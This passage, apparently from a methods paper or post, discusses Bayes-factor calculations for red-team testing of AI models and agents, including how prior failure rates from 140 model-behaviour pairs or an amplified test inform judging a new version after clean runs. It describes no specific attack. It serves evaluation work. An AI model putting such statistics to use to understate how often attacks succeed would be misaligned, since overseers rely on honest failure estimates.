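If H1 is that a new pair's failure rate is drawn at random from those of these 140 pairs, the chance of 300 clean responses is about 71%, and BF01 is only 1.4. This alternative would be a poor choice for most red teams because the behaviours include using a dash and writing a Chinese character, the prompts are not attacks, and the model is very small. A team testing attacks on an agent needs rates for attacks on similar agents. It could use those rates in the same calculation, and a reader could see where the alternative came from.

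The measured rates don't have to be very precise. Suppose an amplified test estimates the previous version's failure rate at 1 in 10,000, to within a factor of three either way, and the new version then passes all 2,000 direct runs. The Bayes factor for a failure rate of exactly zero against the old rate is 1.2, and that error range only moves it between 1.07 and 1.8.
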